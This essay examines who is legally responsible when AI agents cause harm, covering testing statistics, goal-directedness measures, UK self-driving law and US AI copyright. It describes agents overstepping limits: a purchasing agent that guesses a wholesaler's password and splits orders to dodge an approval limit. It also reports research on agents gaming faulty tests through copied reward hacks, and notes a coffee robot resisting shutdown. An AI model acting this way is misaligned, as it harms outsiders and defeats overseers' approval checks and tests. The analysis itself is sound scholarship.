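Operators and providers often argue in their defence that the agent never misbehaved in testing. Suppose the provider ran the purchasing agent 1,000 times before release and it never guessed a password. The true rate could still be above zero. If the chance of the behaviour in each run is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the test rules out any higher rate with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

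The table applies the same formula to larger tests. Its last column shows how often the behaviour would appear if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

| Number of runs | 95% upper bound on the rate if nothing happens | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 99.3% |

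A provider that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing this behaviour, but its customers would almost certainly encounter it within 50,000 runs. Much rarer failures take far more runs to rule out. A tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation needed for tight bounds on such rates as prohibitive.

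Matthias thought statistics of this kind were useless for assigning responsibility because, even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that does not guarantee against an error. But a claimant can prove negligence without showing that the defendant could have guaranteed safety. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

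Suppose the office agent does 20 jobs a day, or 5,000 a year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company should expect one break-in every two years. If each costs $30,000, the average loss is $15,000 a year. Requiring a click before the agent logs in to a new site would cost much less than that, so a company that knew the rate, or should have known it, looks careless if it left that step out.

The office company probably would not know, because it has a 61% chance of getting through the year without a break-in. A provider with 1,000 customers like this one would see about 500 break-ins a year. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly notes that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

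All these figures hold only if the runs are independent and similar, both to one another and to the agent's real work. Testers can easily end up with runs that aren't independent. If they ran the agent 50 times on each of 20 supplier websites, and its behaviour depends mainly on the website, the 1,000 runs are closer to 20 independent tests. Twenty clean tests rule out only rates above about 14%. An investigator should therefore ask how many different situations the tests covered, as well as how many runs there were.

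### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

A test can show how close an agent came to misbehaving, as well as whether it did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour. When the ten highest probabilities are plotted on a suitable scale against how rare each one is among the prompts, they tend to lie near a straight line. The researchers therefore extend the line to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

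Researchers used test sets of up to 1,000 prompts to predict what would happen with tens of thousands. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

One of their experiments is close to the operator's situation. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, for jobs such as sales and medical advice. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions that each included a misaligned answer, such as one that would increase the model's own power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is where forecasts are most needed. Answering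 multiple-choice questions also differs from acting with tools.

The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack, the line describes only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast can be much too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. They note that a more sophisticated forecast may not help, because scores on common inputs may carry little information about rare ones.

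Researchers have proposed retraining the model so that its behaviour on ordinary inputs better predicts its worst behaviour. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. If the method works on commercial agents, how predictable an agent is will depend partly on how its developer designs it, and the developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

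Testing a prompt only once can be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but over 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. Rewording a request, even without intending to trick the model, could change the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude. An investigator who reruns the manager's instruction a few hundred times to see whether the break-in was predictable might therefore get a very different rate with slightly different wording.

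Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then correct the count mathematically. This requires access to the inside of the model, which an operator who rents a model does not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a method that doesn't need this access, and uses it to estimate how often prompts make twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimate depends on which prompts count as typical, and in a lawsuit each side would probably propose its own set.

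### When agents see one another's work

Agents that work in teams violate the assumption of independence more seriously. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. The study counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

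Vaid ran every agent on the same model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A safety estimate based on single agents can greatly understate the risk that a whole group will cheat, as a rough calculation shows. If four agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all four will cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. If instead one agent has a 7% chance of cheating, and each of the other three has a 94% chance of copying the cheat after seeing it accepted, all four will cheat about once in 17 attempts. Further tests on agents working alone would not reveal this difference, however many were run.

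Small changes to the setup also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. An operator could easily write that sentence without thinking of it as encouragement to cheat. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

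The 94% figure may not hold for every team of agents. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, though that many runs only rule out cheating rates above about 3.5%. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

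Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour appears to have spread through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it.

Given these experiments, a company that lets several purchasing agents read one another's logs can't rely on the provider's tests of one agent working alone. It would need to test the agents as a team, including a case in which one has already broken a rule and got away with it. Courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time, so a company that set up such a team in 2024 has a better excuse than one that does so now.

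### Whose foresight counts

The developer often knows much more than the operator about what an agent might do. Reed and colleagues describe this knowledge as divided. Developers know their models' limitations and failures but not how customers will use them, while users, who do know their own plans for an agent, may never hear of failures that someone else has found. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Sometimes the developer has no failure to report, because the risk appears only when one company's model is combined with another company's tools.

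Suppose the developer's tests showed that its model guesses passwords in about 1 in 10,000 runs when it has a browser and is told to save money, but the office company never saw the result. Foreseeability is assessed separately for each defendant, so the developer's knowledge does not count against the company. The break-in can therefore be foreseeable for the developer even if it was unforeseeable for the company.

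Sparrow and Matthias both believe in a responsibility gap, but they agree that disclosing a machine's dangers can affect who is responsible. Sparrow thought that if a maker tells buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. Matthias accepted in a footnote that a maker who fails to disclose a lift's dangers might be responsible for selling it, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure.

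How the developer disclosed the result should matter. If the developer told the office manager directly that the agent might guess passwords and recommended an approval step, the manager could not reasonably ignore the warning. If the same fact was on page 140 of a technical report, a bank with a team of AI specialists should probably have found it, but an office of forty people might not be expected to look. A general statement that "AI can make mistakes" should do very little to make the act foreseeable.

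The legal standard covers what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have found out, as well as what the defendant knew, so developers gain less by not testing. A developer whose model runs millions of times a day might have to look for failures too rare for any single customer to detect. The office company might only have to read the provider's warnings and its own logs. If the provider emails its customers on Monday that agents have been guessing passwords, and the manager leaves the browser unrestricted, a break-in on Thursday is foreseeable, though the same break-in a week earlier might not have been.

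## Testing for goal-directedness: whose goal the action served

Suppose nobody at the office company permitted or could have expected the agent's break-in at the wholesaler. The wholesaler can still argue that the agent broke in to save the company money. Under the goal-directedness test, an act stops being the operator's only if it is best explained by a goal other than the one the operator gave the agent.

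An investigator has to name a goal before measuring anything, and should name a rival goal too, because the strength of an agent's pursuit does not show whose goal it is. An agent that searches persistently for cheap toner seems to be acting for the company, but the same persistence would seem to be in service of the agent's own goal if nobody had asked for what it was looking for.

Two goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so every run looked like successful coin collecting. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

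It is also better to describe the company's goal as "cheap toner" and leave limits on the means to the test for permission. If the goal were "cheap toner by lawful means", no break-in could serve it, and this test would only repeat the test for permission.

### How far the agent pushed towards an outcome

One way to measure pursuit is to compare what an agent did with the most and the least that any agent could have done. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, starts from a model of the agent's surroundings and calculates two probabilities. P_max is the highest chance of reaching the outcome that any policy gives, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. P_min is the lowest. The agent's own chance, P_agent, lies somewhere between them, and its relative position is the "intention quotient":

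(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the wholesaler's order database is so old that it would have a 10% chance of failing that week even if an agent did everything possible to protect it. An agent trying to destroy it would succeed 90% of the time. An investigator runs the purchasing agent many times in a copy of the system, and the database fails in 70% of the runs. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75.

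The gap between the two extremes, here 0.8, measures how much the agent's choices mattered. If the extremes had been 0.85 and 0.90 and the agent's figure 0.89, the quotient would have been slightly higher, at 0.8, but it would mean very little because the database would probably have failed whatever the agent did.

Cano Córdoba tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. If the average gap was at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counted as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the original collision the quotient was 0.73 and the gap was 0.18, so the case was undecided. The program then varied the puddle, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. After 20 variations the quotient was 0.84 and the gap was 0.50, which met both thresholds for a finding of intention.

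That finding was correct, since the car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could. A cautious driver scored 0.14, while a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian entirely scored 0.53, and its case was still undecided after 100 scenarios. The drivers were hand-built and tested in a small simulation, and the thesis describes the thresholds as arbitrary choices that a court would adapt to its standard of proof.

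However, the method gives a misleading answer in the database case. The purchasing agent only just reaches the threshold for intending to corrupt the database, although the corruption was a by-product of copying the price list. A high quotient shows that the agent's behaviour made an outcome likely, not that the agent was pursuing it. Cano Córdoba accepts this limitation and gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and so appears to speed on purpose in slow areas. This car is as dangerous to other road users as one that does speed on purpose, which is a good reason to use the quotient for assessing safety. But a judge who wants to know whose goal an act served needs to distinguish between the two cars.

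### How well a goal predicts the agent's choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, works as follows:

1. The investigator names a goal and gives each possible outcome a value.
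2. For every level of success, a program finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. The result is a family of imaginary agents, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing beyond the goal.
3. The program picks the imaginary agent that best predicts what the real one did.
4. It subtracts how well random guessing would have predicted the same choices.

In symbols:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln *p* − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

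Here *p* is the probability that an imaginary agent assigns to the choice the real agent made, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, E averages over the real agent's behaviour, and "max" selects the best predictor. The result is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose the purchasing agent repeatedly chooses between two offers and takes the cheaper one 90% of the time. The best predictor assigns the cheaper offer probability 0.9. Its average score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 nats per decision, out of a maximum of 0.69.

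| How often the agent takes the cheaper offer | MEG for the goal of saving money, in nats per decision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The score measures the strength of the evidence. After 20 decisions at 0.37 nats each, the record is typically about 1,600 times more probable if the agent was pursuing savings than if it was choosing at random.

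An agent that takes the more expensive of two offers nine times out of ten gets the same MEG score as one that takes the cheaper offer that often. This is because MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how unlikely the behaviour was to be accidental, and consistently wasting money isn't accidental either. But a judge would be very unlikely to call an agent that works against the company's goal the company's instrument. They mention a simple remedy, making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, and anyone using MEG for attribution should adopt it.

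In a real dispute, the alternative to the operator's goal is usually another goal rather than random choice. Suppose the provider owns one of two toner suppliers, and the agent buys from that supplier in all 100 orders, although it is cheaper in only 90. If every order counts equally, the agent scores 0.37 for saving money and the maximum 0.69 for favouring the provider's supplier. An investigator who tested only for savings would conclude that the agent served the company fairly well. Only the ten orders in which the two goals conflict can distinguish between them, so those are the ones an investigator needs to find.

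Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that crossed a grid to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, a perfect agent's goal-directedness score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have got there. Similarly, almost any purchasing agent will keep an office stocked with paper, so keeping it stocked shows very little about what the agent was pursuing.

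MEG also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. If signing long contracts were the office agent's only way to save money, it would score at least as high for signing them as for saving money. A high score for signing them would therefore not show that the agent had replaced the manager's goal with its own.

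### What the agent would do if the facts were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would stay put if the pipe were wider.

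The equivalent test for the office agent would be to make the five-year contract more expensive than monthly orders, let the agent see this, and watch whether it still signs. If it stops signing, the savings were probably part of the reason it signed before. If it still signs, there was some other reason.

Applied strictly, the test excludes many systems that people call agents. A thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. An agent trained by trial and error usually has a fixed policy once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues classify the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished product. A language model's internal settings are normally fixed too, but it can respond to a new price that it reads on a web page. It can therefore pass the test when it is told about a change,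 yet fail when the change contradicts habits learned in training. In that case, the model's training explains its behaviour, so an investigator has reason to look at the developer.

Ward and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to define intention. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he were sure of the money anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed regardless.

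Unlike the intention quotient, the definition handles the corrupted database case correctly. If the wholesaler had emailed its price list to the office, the agent would presumably not have guessed the password. If the database had already been corrupt, the agent would still have wanted the prices. The agent therefore intended to get the prices but not to corrupt the database.

The steps an agent takes toward a goal also count as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes, if it needs all of these to succeed. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent intended to enter the wholesaler's system. Showing that an agent intended an act therefore doesn't show that the act was the agent's own, because it may have been a means to the operator's goal.

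Nobody can easily look up what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour alone. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. On this test, it had intended to get the user an ambulance.
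- The researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting once the user had said the word, and kept trying when the user said "apple" instead.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused.

In the last result, GPT-4 most likely stopped helping because the extra sentence, which the researchers meant only to change what the user already knew, also drew attention to what the text was about. Taken literally, the result would mean that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew. These were a few conversations with a model that is now several generations old, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is on current agents.

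### Applying the measures to a deployed agent

The formal measures require a model of the agent's surroundings, a list of goals it might have been pursuing, and a way to rerun events under different conditions, which an investigator seldom has. The simulated street in the car experiment had about 120,000 possible states, and nobody has a comparable model of the open web. MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG cannot be computed from observations alone, because the investigator must be able to try different policies in the same environment. The toner calculation above was possible only because each decision had two known options with known prices.

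Even in a perfect simulation, the result depends on which goals the investigator lists. If the list omits the goal the agent was pursuing, every score may be low, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal. If the list is too broad, every action fits some goal. At the extreme, an agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions always gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text reveals little.

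An investigator can still run a rough version of the causal test if the harness kept good records. The investigator recreates the situation just before the disputed act, using a mock version of the wholesaler's site, and changes one fact at a time. The figures below are invented to show how to interpret such an experiment.

| What the investigator changes | Runs in which the agent guesses the password |
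|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 100 |
| The wholesaler's price list is already in the agent's files | 2 of 100 |
| A notice warns that the order database is corrupt but the price list still works | 39 of 100 |
| The manager's instruction no longer mentions costs | 3 of 100 |

The agent stops breaking in once it has the prices, so it was after the prices. The notice about the database makes no difference, which suggests the corruption was a side effect. The last row matters most for attribution, because the break-ins almost stop when the manager no longer wants to save money. If they had continued at the same rate, the agent would have been serving some other goal.

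Such an experiment can go wrong if the provider has replaced the model since the incident, or if the imitation site looks fake enough to change the agent's behaviour. Each change should also appear in several wordings, to avoid a repeat of the C-4 result. But an operator that kept its records can run the experiment without a theory of the agent's mind.

### Whether written reasoning shows the goal

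Many agents write a plan before they call a tool, and the log may preserve it. A note such as "two orders of $190 will each stay under the $200 limit" is some evidence of why the agent split its toner order, but the strength of that evidence depends on when the model wrote the note and what it contains.

A plan written before the act can influence it, because the harness feeds the model's earlier text back to it at each step. If the manager asks the agent on Friday why it split Monday's order, the answer can't have influenced the split, and the model may have little more to base it on than the log, which the investigator can also read.

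Even an earlier plan can be incomplete. A model produces its reasoning the same way it produces any other text, which doesn't ensure that the reasoning mentions everything that affected the choice. For example, an agent that favours the provider's supplier might write only about price and delivery times.

One test is whether the agent would have written the same words while pursuing a different goal. "I should find the cheapest toner for the user" is weak evidence, since it repeats the manager's instruction and would probably appear either way. The note about the $200 limit is stronger evidence, because an agent making an innocent mistake would have no reason to write it. In one version of the banana game, GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey". But Ward and colleagues had told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", and had asked it to show its reasoning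 towards the goal. The better evidence is that it stopped hinting as soon as the user had said "banana".

An investigator can also test whether the note influenced the agent by replacing it in the record with a plan for one $380 order and letting the agent continue. If the agent places a single order and asks for approval, the original plan probably mattered. If it still places two $190 orders, something else led it to split the purchase.

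All this depends on having the full text of the agent's reasoning, but the operator may hold only a summary while the provider or developer holds the rest. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that the company most likely to be liable often controls the main evidence, and proposes that courts count missing or selectively kept logs against that company.

### Using the agent's goal as evidence about people

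Legal scholars have begun to include the agent's goal in rules of responsibility. They disagree mainly about whether finding that the agent had a goal the operator never set should release the operator from responsibility or only help a court decide which person is at fault.

*Operational Agency* uses the agent's goal as a substitute for evidence of human intent. It proposes a "permeable legal fiction", under which a court treats an AI system as if it had purposes in order to judge the people who gave it those purposes. The court would look at the developer's training reward, any objective written into the program, and the examples used to refine the model. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. If a developer rewarded a system for keeping users engaged whatever the consequences, and it then produced harmful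 content, that would point towards recklessness or negligence.

The proposal never attributes an act to the AI system itself. It considers the system's goal together with its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what people could have foreseen, and together with its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. It then uses a graph to link the system to everyone who built, adapted, deployed or used it, so that a court can divide the fault among them.

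This approach works best for systems with a narrow, written purpose. No one at the company that trained the office agent's model gave it the aim of saving money on toner, and its general training goals have little to do with the wholesaler's password. The problem is deeper in CoinRun, where the designers wanted an agent that collected coins but got one that ran to the right. A court could have learned from their stated objective what they were trying to build, but not what the agent was pursuing. Someone using this approach therefore also needs behavioural evidence, and should treat a mismatch between the stated objective and the behaviour as a possible sign of careless training or testing, not of bad intent.

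Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to call an AI system's own conduct intentional. They argue that courts infer intent, impute it to companies and sometimes invent it to decide who should bear a risk or a penalty, so intent in law has never been simply a record of what someone was thinking. On this view, a court could weigh a set of factors and treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

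The conduct would still belong to a person. Gervais and Nay treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose acts the law can attribute to human principals through agency law, electronic contracting rules, and the rules that hold employers and companies responsible for what their staff do. They reject legal personhood for AI as unnecessary because attribution already serves the same practical purpose.

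The two proposals could lead to different results for the break-in. Under *Operational Agency*, a court would look at human purposes, find that the manager wanted toner and the developer wanted a useful product, and probably conclude that someone was careless at most. Under *The Phantom Agent*, a court could find that the agent acted intentionally and attribute its conduct to the company. That might help the wholesaler with a civil claim that requires intent, which would otherwise fail because no human intended the break-in. It would also expose an operator to liability for a deliberate wrong that nobody at the company chose, and England would have to change its law on vicarious liability to allow it.

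### When a substituted goal releases the operator

Yao goes further and allows that an agent's goal can break the link between its action and the user, who in the office case is the operator. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who understands intentions as parts of plans. A plan commits people to an aim, rules out conflicting options and leaves the details for later. When people act together, their smaller plans fit into a shared one and they adjust to each other. Yao uses this comparison to find the point at which an agent's steps stopped being part of anything the user had endorsed, without claiming that AI systems really share plans with us.

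The central distinction is between an unauthorised means and a substituted goal. Yao proposes that courts classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, using four questions they can answer from a log. The table applies these questions to the break-in and to an agent that uses the company's server to mine cryptocurrency.

| Question | Guessing the wholesaler's password | Mining cryptocurrency |
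|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall objective? | Yes: cheap supplies | Yes: cheap supplies |
| Do recorded subgoals or tool calls connect it to the act in an ordinary way? | Yes, through the price list | No |
| Was the act within the agent's stated abilities and permissions? | No | No |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as affecting outsiders, without confirmation? | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Unauthorised means | Substituted goal |

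Yao compares an agent that substituted its own goal to an employee on a frolic. In Yao's view, the user's liability then "detaches entirely", and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design because it built a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking. The main example is a companion chatbot that drifts, unprompted, into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves.

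The user may also escape liability when the agent pursues the user's goal by a method the user did not authorise. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the method and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The developer or deployer may then be liable for letting the agent take a high-risk step without asking. A user who knowingly gave the agent sweeping powers may still bear part of the loss.

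Both comparisons are imperfect because a victim can sue an employee on a frolic or an independent contractor in place of the employer or client, but an agent cannot pay. Yao therefore puts the developer in the agent's place. Like Trahan's draft bill, this is hard on a developer that did not supply the harness. If the office company built its own agent on a rented model, it also has far more control over the agent than most clients have over a contractor.

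A single sentence in the log can also change the classification. If the mining agent had written "the proceeds will offset the toner bill", the log would connect the mining to the manager's objective, and a court would have to decide whether mining was an ordinary enough way to pursue it. Because almost anything can be a way to save money, such a broad objective makes it harder to show that an agent substituted a goal of its own. An operator who asks only for lower costs therefore has weaker grounds to complain when the agent finds a strange way to lower them.

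An operator in California would have to present the argument carefully, because "the agent abandoned my goal and pursued its own" is very close to the defence that AB 316 bars. The safer argument, which the statute allows, is that the developer built an agent that could change goals without asking. The operator would then use the same evidence of a substituted goal to show what the developer did wrong.

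## Deciding where a cut-off should fall, and who answers beyond it

Suppose a court applies all three tests to the break-in at the wholesaler and finds that nobody at the office company permitted the break-in or could have expected it, and that it served a goal the manager never set. The court still has to decide whether these findings are enough to release the company from liability and, if so, who should be liable for the damage instead.

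Lawmakers and officials have already set similar cut-offs for self-driving cars and AI-generated images. In Britain, a person in the driving seat is not guilty of a driving offence if an approved car was driving itself. In the United States, a person who types a request into an image generator is usually not the author of the picture.

### When the car is driving itself

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. It passes the self-driving test if it was designed or adapted to travel this way using a particular feature, and can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic rule. The result can vary by place and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in city streets.

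Passing the test does not protect anyone from prosecution unless the Secretary of State for Transport also authorises the vehicle. The authorisation specifies the self-driving feature, how it switches on and off, and where it may operate. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. This entity, in practice a company, is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must also be of good repute and good financial standing.

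While the authorised feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence that arises from how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the user is not guilty. Under the Act, this immunity has several limits:

- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user chose to walk away from.
- It ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time for doing so has run out.
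- Users lose it if they deliberately tamper with the equipment to run the feature somewhere unauthorised.

Users who rely on the immunity in court must prove that they were in charge of a car that was driving itself, and that they had not ignored a demand to take over.

The company does not become guilty in the user's place, so possibly nobody is guilty of running the red light. But the infraction gives the Secretary of State grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. If nobody in the car is in a position to take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Using a car with neither a driver nor this oversight is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

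No driver has yet benefited from the immunity, because the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government plans to present the statement in 2027. Full implementation is expected in the second half of that year, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A separate part of the Act, on permits for driverless passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Companies hoped to launch such services in London by the end of the year, but as of October none had launched anywhere in Europe, as the London Assembly Transport Committee's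 *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports.

The Act's cut-off therefore depends on whether an authorised feature was on at the time of the offence, not on how autonomous the car was. The person in the driving seat has no immunity if the feature was unauthorised, however well it drove the car.

### When the picture is not the user's

US copyright protects expression, such as the particular words or shapes in a work, but not the idea behind it. Long before AI, courts had to decide who the author was when one person had the idea and another carried it out. In one case, a man gave a printer such detailed directions for a set of maps that the printer only had to transcribe them, and the court held that the man was the author. In another, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and made detailed suggestions, but this did not make it an author.

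The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to be its authors.

The Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. Gemini filled in the cat's breed and pose, left out the detailed wooden setting requested in the prompt, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time. The Office compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because revising gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

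The Office also distinguished control from predictability. The painter Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them. He was the author because he controlled how the painting was made. A court assessing negligence would look more to predictability, since an operator can be careless about a foreseeable harm even if it had no control over the agent at the time.

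Some commenters on the Office's study argued that users become authors by accepting a picture they like. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that finding a gallery painting that matches your idea does not make you its painter. The Office agreed that acceptance alone is not enough. Agency law differs because it lets a principal ratify an unauthorised contract. If the office agent signed a supply contract and designed a logo, the manager could adopt the contract but could not become the logo's author just by approving it.

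In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be a human being. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* quotes the court's explanation that works people make with AI can still be protected, as long as the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. The court held that Thaler had waived the argument that he was that person, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, but according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), the Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case.

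*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a better test of the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney, and the image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. As Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains, he compares Midjourney to a camera, which has never prevented photographers from being authors. The Office refused to register the image because he would not exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. The case was still before a federal court in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), so no court had yet adopted the Office's view that even hundreds of prompts give too little control.

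### What a line for agents would be missing

In both self-driving car law and copyright law, a person loses responsibility for, or ownership of, the part they did not control, but the machine does not become responsible for anything. The user-in-charge of a self-driving car doesn't answer for how it drives but still has to pay the toll. An artist who arranges AI-generated pictures in a book can own the copyright in the arrangement but not in the pictures.

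| | Self-driving cars in Britain | AI-generated works in the United States | AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did not control | The motion of the car | The expression in the work | Anything the agent's tools can do |
| Who applies the line | The Secretary of State, before anyone uses the car | The Copyright Office or a court, after the work exists | A court, after the harm |
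| Who takes the person's place | A company named in a register | Nobody, so anyone may copy the work | Unsettled |

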